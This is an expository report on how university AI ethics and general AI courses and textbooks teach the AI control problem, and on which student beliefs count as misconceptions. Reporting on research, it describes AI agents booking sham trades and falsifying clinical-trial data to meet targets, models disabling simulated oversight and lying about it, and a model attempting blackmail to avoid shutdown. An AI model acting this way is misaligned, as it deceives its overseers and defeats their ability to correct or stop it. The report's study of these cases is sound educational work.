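# What university courses teach about AI control, and which misconceptions persist

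## The control problem and what counts as a misconception about it

The control problem is the question of how people can keep advanced AI systems acting as intended, and correct or stop those that do not. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who hand their aims to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) opens its account of the problem with this warning. Universities now teach the subject in AI ethics, general AI and AI safety courses. Students arrive with beliefs about it, and it takes some care to distinguish the mistaken ones from those that are merely unpopular with their teachers.

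### An office agent with a sales target

Suppose a company instructs an AI agent in its sales office to reach $500,000 in sales by the end of the quarter. The agent can read and send email, edit the customer database, grant discounts and issue invoices. It might reach the target by writing good emails to likely buyers, as the sales manager intended. It could also reach the target by selling at a loss, promising features the product lacks, or recording orders that nobody placed. The manager mentioned only the target because a human salesperson would have known which methods were acceptable.

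Getting the agent to take the route the manager meant is half of the control problem. The other half is being able to stop it when she opens the books in week nine and sees the phantom orders. For that, she must have noticed in time, the agent must accept the correction instead of hiding the next batch better, and her way of shutting it down must still work after the agent has spent nine weeks inside the company's systems. Nothing in the story requires the agent to be malicious or conscious.

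*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated something close to this. It put AI agents in charge of six firms in a coffee supply chain and told the two rival roasters that the board wanted $20,000 of revenue in 30 days and would replace whoever missed it. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other their opening stock of 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would then book $30,000 of revenue and be no better off. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival firm, a trade of this kind went through in all three runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused every time.

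The prompt in that experiment nearly invited misconduct, since it said that only revenue counted and left the method to the agents. Three runs per pairing is also very few. Without a target, no agent under evaluation messaged its rival, and adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped the inflated trades. The agents then turned to selling below cost, among other things, which is legal but probably still not what a board wants.

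*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on more jobs. Each of its 40 scenarios gave an agent a performance target, a set of rules and access to files. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients and found 30, so it rewrote the laboratory results of the 25 who had failed the screening and described the change as a correction of data errors. Across twelve models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). Li and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of misconduct in real offices, because they built the scenarios to put targets and rules in conflict. The figures do show that the behaviour occurs and that its frequency varies widely between models.

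### The terms

In AI, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reserves "AI agent" for a system that uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. A system's goal is the outcome its behaviour actually works toward, which may differ from the outcome written in its instructions. A reward is a score that developers use during training to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. The office agent earns no reward when it closes a sale, because its rewards came during training, before the company bought it.

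Alignment means making an AI system's goals or behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define it as the problem of ensuring that a system "is trying to do what a human wants it to do", and they set aside the question of which human. Newcomers are often surprised that, under this definition, an aligned agent can fail through incompetence, and an agent perfectly aligned with a crooked manager will falsify orders when she asks. The control problem is wider than alignment because it also covers whether people can still intervene when alignment has failed. "AI control" also refers to a narrower research programme on ways to constrain harmful behaviour in systems that may be misaligned.

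AI safety, which includes alignment, studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its scope is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and criticizes safety researchers for often behaving as if only catastrophes caused by future systems mattered. AI ethics studies moral questions about AI, which in courses mostly means fairness, privacy, accountability and social effects. Researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

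Bias is systematic error, or unfair treatment of some groups, in a system's outputs. The office agent would show it by offering worse discounts to customers with foreign surnames. (Engineers also use "bias" for a type of number inside a neural network, which has nothing to do with unfairness.)

### How a model comes to behave as it does

Developers of current models begin with pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, they may show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on people's judgements or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. To make an agent, developers then add software that gives the model memory, a browser or access to a company's files.

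Developers choose the data and the rewards, these shape the model's internal structure, and the structure produces the behaviour. Nobody writes a goal into the model the way a programmer writes a line of code. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress how indirect this process is. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in a new situation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference during training.

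Training on a reward can also teach models behaviour that developers did not intend. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models for success in a simulated market, with instructions to stay truthful. They measured a 6.3% rise in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

### Three claims behind the worry

Specification gaming is satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Small cases are well documented. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) retells the case of an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Researchers disagree about whether the problem will persist and grow more dangerous in more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues see early evidence that capable systems exploit faulty feedback more often, whereas Thorstad argues that systems with a good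 grasp of language and morality are much less prone to such mistakes.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. For example, an agent with a sales target is likely to miss it if someone switches the agent off early. Thorstad, a critic of the claim, grants that power may be useful for many goals but finds no good argument that intelligent agents will therefore pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It defends a formal version of the claim but also proves that a tendency to pursue power does not determine how an agent would rank all of its options.

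The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A highly intelligent AI sales agent, for example, could pursue sales without regard to whether its customers can afford the product. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't predict what developers are likely to build, and some philosophers criticize it.

### When a belief is a misconception

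Education researchers have never settled on a widely agreed meaning for "misconception" or for the several terms that compete with it, as Taber (2017) notes in *The Nature of Student Conceptions in Science*. This causes few problems in physics, where a textbook can usually give the right answer. It matters a good deal for the control problem, because a teacher who counts every disagreement with her own forecast as a misconception will find many among her students.

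Under a strict test, a belief is a misconception only if it conflicts with a definition, a valid argument or an observed result. If informed people can disagree about it without making any such mistake, it is a contested view. Philosophers of education have a similar test, the "epistemic criterion", by which teachers should treat a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Warnick and Smith object that its supporters overlook how many dimensions the matter has. Michael Hand, who defended the criterion in 2008, reconsiders the objections in *Revisited* and still supports it. For the narrower task of identifying errors, the criterion's main advantage is that anyone who calls a belief an error must identify the definition, argument or result it conflicts with.

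The claim that bias is the control problem conflicts with the definitions. An agent that quotes higher prices to one ethnic group on its manager's orders, and stops when she changes her mind, is biased but entirely under control. The sham coffee trades were a failure of control, but nobody was treated unfairly as a member of a group. Two related claims are still consistent with the definitions. Unintended bias can be a symptom of poor alignment, and bias can belong within AI safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold.

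"We can always switch it off" depends on the word "always". If the speaker means this agent, in this office, tonight, the sentence is very likely true. If she means every AI system that anyone will ever build, she has drawn a universal conclusion from a few easy cases, and the argument is invalid. A switch helps only if somebody knows to use it in time and the system has left it working. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. That is some way short of an agent defeating a real shutdown, but it does remove any right to assume cooperation. (Theorists have a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, of when a machine benefits from letting a person switch it off.)

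The claim that catastrophe is unlikely is contested, as is its opposite. No definition rules the claim out, and no experiment has refuted it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve attention. Individual estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. A student may still hold the view for a mistaken reason. For example, "Catastrophe is unlikely, because an AI can only do what its programmers wrote" supports a defensible conclusion with a false account of how developers make these systems.

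A misconception can still be useful to the person who holds it. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1993) argued in *Misconceptions Reconceived* that students' early ideas in science and mathematics help them develop expertise, and that teachers are wrong to see only flaws to remove. The belief that an AI can simply be switched off could fairly be treated the same way, since it takes sound knowledge about ordinary software and applies it too broadly.

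### What the evidence can show

Evidence about teaching comes mostly from syllabi, surveys, course questionnaires and before-and-after tests. A syllabus records the topics, readings, tasks and number of weeks a teacher planned. Researchers can code and compare hundreds of syllabi, but cannot learn from them what the lecturer said, whether anyone did the reading, or what students believed afterwards. The absence of the phrase "control problem" from a syllabus proves little, because a class on designing rewards may teach specification gaming thoroughly without using it. Universities that publish their syllabi may also differ from those that do not.

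Surveys measure belief more directly, but their results depend on who answers and how they read the question. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about 10%. Most of those he approached were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship. He asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Someone who agrees may be thinking of today's chatbots or of any machine at all, and only the latter belief is an error. Field also found that the people least worried about catastrophe knew the fewest safety terms. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether learning the terms raises concern or worried people are more likely to learn them.

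End-of-term course questionnaires are good for finding out whether a course was clear, well paced and worth the effort. They are poor evidence of learning, because students can wrongly believe they understand shutdown, and those who gave up early seldom fill in the form.

In a before-and-after test, people answer the same questions before and after a course or reading, so researchers can detect change. To attribute the change to the course, they need a comparison group, because students also read the news, remember the questions and guess what the teacher hopes to hear. Field's study had one. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings, including a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and collected ratings of nine statements before and after. But the experts gave both sets of ratings in the same sitting, so the study does not show whether any shift lasted.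 Several of the statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", are contested views, and a reader who changes her rating of one has not necessarily corrected a mistake.

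## How much of it appears in AI ethics and general AI courses

Researchers usually study what universities teach about AI by collecting syllabi and checking each one against a list of topics. The lists nearly always include bias and privacy. None of the studies below reports a separate figure for the control problem, so its share can only be estimated from related topics such as "future of AI" or "safety and robustness". By these rough estimates, it is a minor topic, and most samples cover it much less than bias and privacy.

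### The count of 2020

*More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) analysed 51 American courses, of which 31 were standalone AI ethics courses from 22 universities and 20 were technical courses in AI or machine learning that included some ethics. Two researchers read the syllabi and course descriptions, grouped the topics they found into categories, and then applied the categories to the whole set.

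Bias appeared in 87% of the ethics courses, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. Philosophy and morality appeared in 45%, as did the social consequences of algorithms, such as filter bubbles. Privacy appeared in 32% and "Future of AI" in 26%. Only the history of AI appeared in fewer courses.

The "future of AI" category included the future of jobs, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the singularity (a hypothetical point after which AI improves in ways people can't predict). The debates that courses used included the public quarrel between Elon Musk, who wanted AI regulated early, and Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Musk's fears were harmful.

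The 26% may be too high or too low as a share of courses that taught the control problem. Some of those eight courses may have discussed only jobs. Garrett and colleagues also filed the "potential existential threat of AI" under philosophy and morality, a category of fourteen courses that also included the question of how people will build morals into AI systems, which is close to alignment. If the two groups did not overlap and every course in them touched on control, the total would be 22 of 31, but the same percentages are also compatible with only a handful. Garrett and colleagues warn that their categories have fuzzy boundaries and that the percentages are a poor guide to importance.

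Technical courses offered less. An earlier review by Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues, which Garrett and colleagues cite, covered nearly 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at leading American departments. Only 12% of the technical ones mentioned any ethics topic, even though the reviewers counted generously. The 20 technical courses in the 2020 study therefore belonged to a minority, and most of their teachers left ethics to the last two classes. One listed it for discussion "if time allows". The most common topics were bias, fairness and privacy, which teachers may have presented as mathematical properties of a model.

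### When software finds the topics

*Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger sample, 166 courses from 105 universities around the world. Javed and colleagues identified the topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Its only input is which words occur in which documents, and it adjusts the topics to account for those words as well as possible. The number of topics is fixed in advance, and Javed and colleagues chose it using a score that measures how well the words within a topic belong together.

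Topic modeling produced ten topics, none of them AI control. Five concerned course administration. Two experts named the other five, mainly from the 15 most probable words in each: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications.

That result would be unsurprising even if a fair number of the courses did teach the control problem, because topic modelling is good at finding what a large body of text is mostly about but bad at establishing that a rare subject is absent. Suppose that 20 of the 166 courses gave the control problem one week out of fourteen. It would then fill 20 of 2,324 teaching weeks, or less than 1%. The model has only ten topics, and half of them are taken up by administrative text, so using one for those 20 weeks would improve it very little. Words like "superintelligence" would more likely end up in the philosophy topic, ranked below fifteenth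 place, where nobody naming the topic would notice them.

This problem gets worse with fewer topics. In *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, Hooper and Lunn (2024) applied the same method to 45 AI ethics syllabi. They used two topics because an earlier test had shown that the syllabi split best into two groups. Data, bias, privacy and fairness were the most prominent. A subject would have to appear in nearly every syllabus to show up in a two-topic analysis.

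### Newer counts, 2025 and 2026

Hand-coding is slower but can pick up a single line in a syllabus. For *AI Ethics Education in India* (2025), Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi gathered 3,395 syllabi in computer science and related subjects that India's top 100 engineering institutions had put online. Only 75 courses, or 2.21%, contained any substantive AI ethics. This figure is not comparable with the 12% from the United States, because the Indian sample was not limited to AI and data science courses. Of the 75 courses, 60% covered AI ethics in one session, 20% covered it in two, and only 7% were entirely about it.

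This is the only study in the group with a code that has "safety" in its name. "AI safety and robustness" appeared in 12 of the 75 courses (16%), compared with 18% for algorithmic bias and fairness and 42% for privacy, the most common topic. The safety code covers reliability, resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, and safe reinforcement learning (methods that keep a learning system from doing damage while it learns). Some of that belongs to the control problem and some is ordinary engineering. "Value misalignment" is part of a separate code for concerns about generative AI, which also covers misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). Eight courses had that code. Together, the two codes cover at most 20 courses, or 0.6% of the syllabi collected, and those courses may not all have taught control. In their review of earlier literature,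 Mittal and colleagues mention a safety test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, but their table of topics has no row for loss of control.

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, October 2025) examined 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored each syllabus on 20 criteria for inclusive teaching and fairness, in turn as an instructor, a department chair, an internal reviewer and an outside reviewer. The most common themes it identified were ethics, fairness and social impact. Themes in the graduate courses also included transparency, accountability and robustness. The reported themes do not include alignment, loss of control or existential risk.

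The study's design made that outcome likely. Andrews and colleagues searched for syllabi with phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", and their prompt offered equity, fairness and social impact as examples of themes. The model also miscounted, at one point reporting more syllabi than the dataset contained, so the researchers checked its counts by hand. The study is decent evidence about how fairness courses treat justice, which was its purpose, but it provides little evidence about how courses treat control.

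The most useful recent figures come from an engineering education paper. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) coded the topics in 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025, all found through Google, into four categories, counting each topic once per syllabus. "Beyond the Horizon", for futuristic concepts like the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, received 9 of the 285 codes, about 3%. "Here and Now", for present applications and their problems, received 127, "Practical Guidance", for principles such as fairness and accountability, received 93, and "Timeless Foundations", for definitions and ethical theory, received 56.

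The nine codes could come from nine syllabi or fewer, so at most 38% of the courses had a topic of this kind. This doesn't show whether coverage has risen or fallen since Garrett and colleagues found 26% for "future of AI". Hooper's checklist for teachers lists existential risk and superintelligence under the same category, but they have no separate count.

The category also reflects how futuristic a topic sounds rather than whether it concerns control. Hooper's rules exclude present applications from "Beyond the Horizon" unless they have a speculative framing. A class on the coffee-trading agents that booked sham sales to reach a revenue target would presumably count as "Here and Now", along with predictive policing. The 3% may therefore leave out some teaching about control and include talk about the singularity that has little to do with it.

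*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, June 2026) reports early findings from a dataset of 16 courses, of which Zare and colleagues had analysed only six in depth. All six covered harms to society. The examples given are bias, privacy risks, misinformation, surveillance, job losses and gaps in accountability, and do not include loss of control. They excluded courses that dealt only with technical implementation, which could shut out a purely technical course on alignment. Six courses are also too few to support a percentage.

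Research on teaching has a similar emphasis. *AI ethics education* (Hillis, Bhattacharjee et al., 2026) screened 50,766 records and kept 43 studies of how universities teach AI ethics. The curricula in those studies concentrated on bias, fairness and privacy. The review names safety among the themes on which prominent AI ethics guidelines agree, but it set out to evaluate coverage of fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and governance.

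### General AI courses and degrees

In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched 569 American institutions and read the requirements of 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors. They found that 37.9% of the majors and 24.1% of the minors require a course in responsible or ethical AI, while 92% of the majors require a general AI course and 77% require machine learning. Students in most of these programs can therefore graduate without a dedicated ethics course, and those who do must learn about control in their technical courses, in an elective or outside the degree, if they learn about it at all.

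Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 types, none of them for safety or alignment, so a required course on the subject would have to go under "Responsible/Ethical AI" or "Miscellaneous AI". An older comparison, *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses* (Xia, Li and Li, 2024), grouped 750 course names from 29 universities and reported a cluster for ethics and society but none for safety. Names are weak evidence of what a course covers, since one called "Reinforcement Learning" may include two weeks on badly chosen rewards.

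Courses on language models are a good place to look for such hidden material. *Which course?* (2026) describes one that covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward, and gives an overview of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts. Both are standard tools of alignment research, but the course teaches them as part of how language models work, so a researcher searching syllabi for "ethics", "risk" or "control" could easily miss them. A student who learns reinforcement learning from human feedback this way may know a lot about how developers shape a model's behaviour without having heard of the control problem.

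In the newest count, *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026) examined the advertised curricula of 36 programmes that teach AI for health care. Ethics appeared in 29 of them (80.6%), counting any public mention of ethics, responsible AI, fairness, bias, privacy or regulatory compliance. The study had no category for control, although a clinician's ability to overrule or switch off a system seems a natural topic for a hospital.

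No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many ethics or general AI courses cover AI safety in the sense used here. The Indian figure of 16% is the nearest, and *Beyond Prompting*, a 2026 survey of safety curricula, covers a different kind of course. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabi from a Texas university for their rules on students' use of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*. A similar search for shutdown, human oversight and faulty rewards would be feasible, but someone would have to check a sample by hand, given the trouble GPT-4o-mini had with 24 syllabi.

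### What the documents leave out

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Their four samples overlap and rely on similar volunteers, so they would tend to agree even if they weren't typical. Garrett and colleagues took their ethics syllabi from a crowdsourced public collection, which they suspect over-represents teachers who are active on social media. Casey Fiesler, one of Garrett's co-authors, maintains a public list of such syllabi. Javed and colleagues took 123 of their 166 courses from that list, and both Hooper and Lunn and Zare and colleagues also drew on it.

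Missing documents also make coverage hard to measure. Fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions had curricula or detailed syllabi on their websites. Giancotti and colleagues counted a topic as not covered when a programme's materials did not mention it, which may understate what programmes with short web pages teach. They think overstatement is the larger error, because marketing tends to exaggerate coverage of topics that society values. That would inflate the figures for ethics, but probably has less effect on those for control, which few departments would think to advertise.

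All these counts are also unweighted by enrolment, so a compulsory lecture course with 600 students and an optional seminar with 12 each add one to the total. The share of students who are taught about control is lower than the share of courses that cover it if the topic appears mainly in small philosophy seminars, and higher if it appears mainly in big introductory courses.

For a reader interested in misconceptions, the worst gap is that syllabi don't show what is taught in the lecture. Suppose two courses each list "superintelligence" for week eleven. In one, the lecturer shows clips of robot uprisings and asks whether machines will come to hate us. In the other, the lecturer explains why an agent with an ordinary goal might have a reason to avoid being switched off. A coder would record the same entry for both, though the first class may well give students a misconception they did not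 have before.

### Present harms or control

The argument for spending most class time on present harms begins with the better evidence for them. Giancotti and colleagues describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that ran in hundreds of American hospitals before outside investigators found that it missed two thirds of cases. They also describe an algorithm that guided care for millions of patients and used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Students can study how such failures happened and how investigators found them, whereas a class on how an AI might escape human control in 2040 has no comparable record to examine. Many students will also soon work on similar systems.

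Courses also have little time to spare. Where ethics gets one session, as in most of the Indian courses that include it, adding a second subject would leave both half taught. Coverage of present harms is already uneven. Only 8 of the 36 health programmes taught where clinical data come from or how their source affects a model, and Andrews and colleagues found that justice was among the least discussed themes in courses about fairness.

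Control also competes with other topics for teaching time. Garrett and colleagues wanted more on accessibility for people with disabilities, which one course in their sample mentioned. Hooper wanted more on the environment, which received 9 codes, as many as "Beyond the Horizon". Nearly everyone who analyses syllabi finds that the subject they care about is missing, so advocates of control need a better argument for adding it than its absence.

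Those who want these courses to cover control have at least two arguments. The first is that control is no longer only about the future, and teaching it under "the future of AI" makes it look more speculative than it is. In experiments, current agents have falsified records to reach a target, and Li and colleagues saw this happen with clinical-trial data. Teachers can therefore use cases as concrete as the sepsis program, though most come from laboratories. The second is that computing students will set the rewards and permissions of the agents that companies deploy, and design the ways to stop them. Learning to test a model for unequal treatment of different groups does not in itself teach them to ask whether anyone could stop it, though how far bias and control are separate problems is an open question. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching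 assistant, argues for more courses devoted to safety, but an elective reaches only the students who choose it.

The first case is strong enough to justify giving present harms most of an ethics course, but not to justify leaving control out. One week of a fourteen-week course is about 7% of the time, which seems reasonable for a subject that students may not meet elsewhere in their degree. In a technical course with a single hour for ethics, control probably fits better in the technical lecture on rewards or agents, where it takes no time from the hour on bias.

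Teachers can also use some cases to cover both fairness and control. The designers of the health-care algorithm wanted to find the sickest patients but built it to predict spending. A teacher can use that decision to show how a system comes to treat a group unfairly, and then ask what happens when a more capable system pursues the wrong target and can act without waiting for a doctor.

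## What textbooks and curriculum guidelines say about control

A syllabus rarely includes what the lecturer said about control, but it does list the textbooks, which are the best available clue to the arguments encountered by students who did the reading. The main textbooks differ on what kind of problem control is, and each account helps students avoid some misconceptions but leaves them open to others.

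### A machine with the wrong objective

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), now in its fourth edition, is the standard introduction to the field. Five Books, a book recommendation site, reports that it is among the top-ranked AI textbooks in the Open Syllabus database.

Earlier editions of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* assumed that an agent has a fixed objective and knows what it is. The fourth edition drops that assumption because designers can seldom specify everything they want. Russell and Norvig give the example of a self-driving car meant to arrive safely. Every road carries some risk, so a car that put safety above everything would stay in the garage. They also imagine a chess program capable enough to act beyond the board, which might blackmail its opponent because its only objective is to win. They propose a machine that pursues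 people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, to learn from what people do and, under some conditions, to let them switch it off.

This argument takes up little of the book. In the global edition, Russell and Norvig spend three pages of the first chapter on the risks and benefits of AI (49 to 52). A chapter on lotteries and utility functions ends with four pages on unknown preferences, including deference to humans (543 to 547). Three more pages cover inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. AI safety is also the last of seven topics in a 19-page survey of ethics, after weapons, privacy, fairness, trust, jobs and robot rights. Even counting all 19 pages, these sections make up under 3% of roughly 1,050 pages of text.

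The fourth edition still differs greatly from older ones. The corresponding chapter of the second edition, *Philosophical Foundations*, listed six worries about AI. Lost jobs came first, then too much or too little leisure, and the possible end of the human race came last. The fourth edition introduces the problem in chapter one, as a flaw in the usual way of designing any agent.

A student could complete two of AIMA's online problem sets without using the fourth edition's main argument about control. AIMA Exercises' *Making Simple Decisions*, the set for the chapter on utility, has about two dozen problems. Students work out the value of an unopened anchovy candy and whether Sam should buy a textbook, but no problem deals with unknown preferences, deference or switching a machine off. AIMA Exercises' *Philosophical Foundations*, which uses an older edition's chapter title, has twelve questions.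 Three are about threats from AI in general terms, such as how they compare with threats from nuclear technology.

Teachers who leave safety to the chapter with "safety" in its title may skip that argument too. Aurnova's *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI*, a lecture in a course built on the book, gives the chapter one hour. Alignment shares the hour with bias, privacy, weapons, the Turing test and the question of whether machines can think. The pages on deference are in a different chapter altogether. (A book on the reading list may not shape the course at all. At least one introductory course listed Russell and Norvig but did not run on it.)

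A student who does read these passages should find it hard to keep believing that a dangerous machine must be malicious or conscious, or that a machine will naturally do what its owner meant. The chess program pursues its objective and nothing else. The coin-collecting agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was sensible, which shows that specifying an objective carefully isn't always enough. A student may miss this if she pictures an engineer typing the objective in, and conclude that a more careful engineer would solve the problem.

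### Rewards and losses in the technical books

*Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the standard textbook on the subject, teaches the same lesson on a smaller scale, mostly without using alignment terms. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that earned points for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them but still lose the game.

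Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* includes an exercise on specifying rewards. A designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and the robot never gets any better at escaping. Students must say what has gone wrong and whether the designer has communicated what she wants. She hasn't, because the robot earns the same reward whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. This exercise tests one part of the control problem better than anything in the two Russell and Norvig exercise sets, but a researcher searching course documents for "alignment" would miss it.

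In their last chapter, Sutton and Barto warn that an agent may find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward. They think the hazards are not completely different from those that engineers have already managed in related methods of optimisation and control. This view is contested, and it is a useful contrast to more alarming books. Because the agent's task in their exercises is by definition to maximise reward, students may assume that a trained model still seeks reward after training ends, but whether it does depends on the model.

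*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has no chapter on safety, alignment or ethics. Bengio later led the International AI Safety Report, so the omission reflects the book's date and purpose more than its authors' opinions. Goodfellow also contributed to the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, whose 35-page chapter on deep learning has no section on safety either. Students of such material learn to judge a network by its error on new data, usually drawn from the same source as the training data. This test is sound for many purposes, but the coin agent would have passed it.

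### One hazard among many

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers control at much greater length. Its section on alignment (pages 150 to 169) is mostly about deception and the pursuit of power, and ends with techniques for controlling AI systems. The section is part of a chapter on the safety of single systems, which also covers monitoring and robustness. The next chapter, which is about as long, covers safety engineering. The book's website has quizzes and discussion questions.

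Hendrycks sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive races, failures within organisations, and "rogue AIs". Control, as this report uses the term, falls mostly under the last category. Students who learn this scheme will understand that an AI disaster can begin without a machine escaping its owners.

The engineering chapter should also discourage readers from relying on a single off switch. It covers eight principles of safe design, including redundancy, giving each component only the access it needs, and fail-safes, which bring a system to a safe state when something breaks. A shutdown button is one layer of protection, and engineers plan for its failure. In the earlier sales office example, they would have limited the agent's permission to issue invoices well before anyone needed to shut it down.

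Russell and Norvig describe the problem of a badly chosen objective, and Hendrycks goes further by explaining how a model can acquire its own goals in training. A model trained to solve mazes might learn a simple rule, such as keeping its right hand on the wall, or a general method of searching for routes. A model that learns the general method is a "mesa-optimizer", a system produced by training that itself searches for ways to achieve something. As with the coin agent, good results in training do not show which goal it has learned. This account corrects the belief that an AI can have only the goals its programmers wrote.

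Some of the explanations may create new confusions. To show how a means can become an end, Hendrycks describes a teenager who listens to a band to fit in with a group and comes to love the music, and a seven-year-old who joins the Cub Scouts for the activities and comes to value the pack. These memorable analogies could lead a reader to think that an AI develops attachments as a child does, which the argument does not require. His gravest warning is that the outcome could be catastrophic if a system's goals differ from ours and it is sufficiently more intelligent and powerful than we are, but students in a hurry tend to overlook these conditions.

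Engineering methods can also encourage complacency. Fault trees and backup systems work well on components that fail by accident, but a capable agent might look for gaps between the layers of protection, so a student who has learned only the checklist could overrate it. Hendrycks spends much of the chapter on the limits of such methods and on failures that arise from a whole organisation, but students would miss this if their teacher assigned only the design principles.

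Hendrycks discusses fairness separately, in eleven pages within the book's later part on ethics and society. Readers are therefore unlikely to mistake bias for the control problem, but they could conclude that bias isn't a safety issue. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would dispute that, and Hendrycks's own introduction lists bias among the challenges of making single systems safer. He leaves many present harms, such as privacy breaches and misinformation, to other authors who he thinks have covered them well, so a course that used only his book would give a lopsided view of AI's effects on society.

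### The end of the ethics survey

AI ethics has no standard textbook equivalent to Russell and Norvig's in AI. Philosophers who shared their teaching materials in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of AI / AI Ethics Syllabi, Lessons, Readings* mostly named papers and books for general readers. One course used only films, television programmes and documentaries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is free, thorough and about as close to a common text as the subject has. Its author, Vincent Müller, wants to move discussion "from vague fears to well-understood problems" and to deflate the non-issues. He covers privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, employment, autonomous systems and other topics before discussing control at the end, in the section on the singularity. He defines the control problem narrowly as how people can remain in control of an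 AI system once it is superintelligent, and more widely as something close to alignment.

Placing the topic there helps students see that superintelligence is a hypothesis with critics, so they are less likely to treat a forecast of catastrophe as an established result. But a student who remembers only the narrow definition will not recognise a failure of control in an ordinary company. The agents that booked sham coffee sales, for example, were nowhere near superintelligent. Such a student may also conclude that the subject is not yet urgent.

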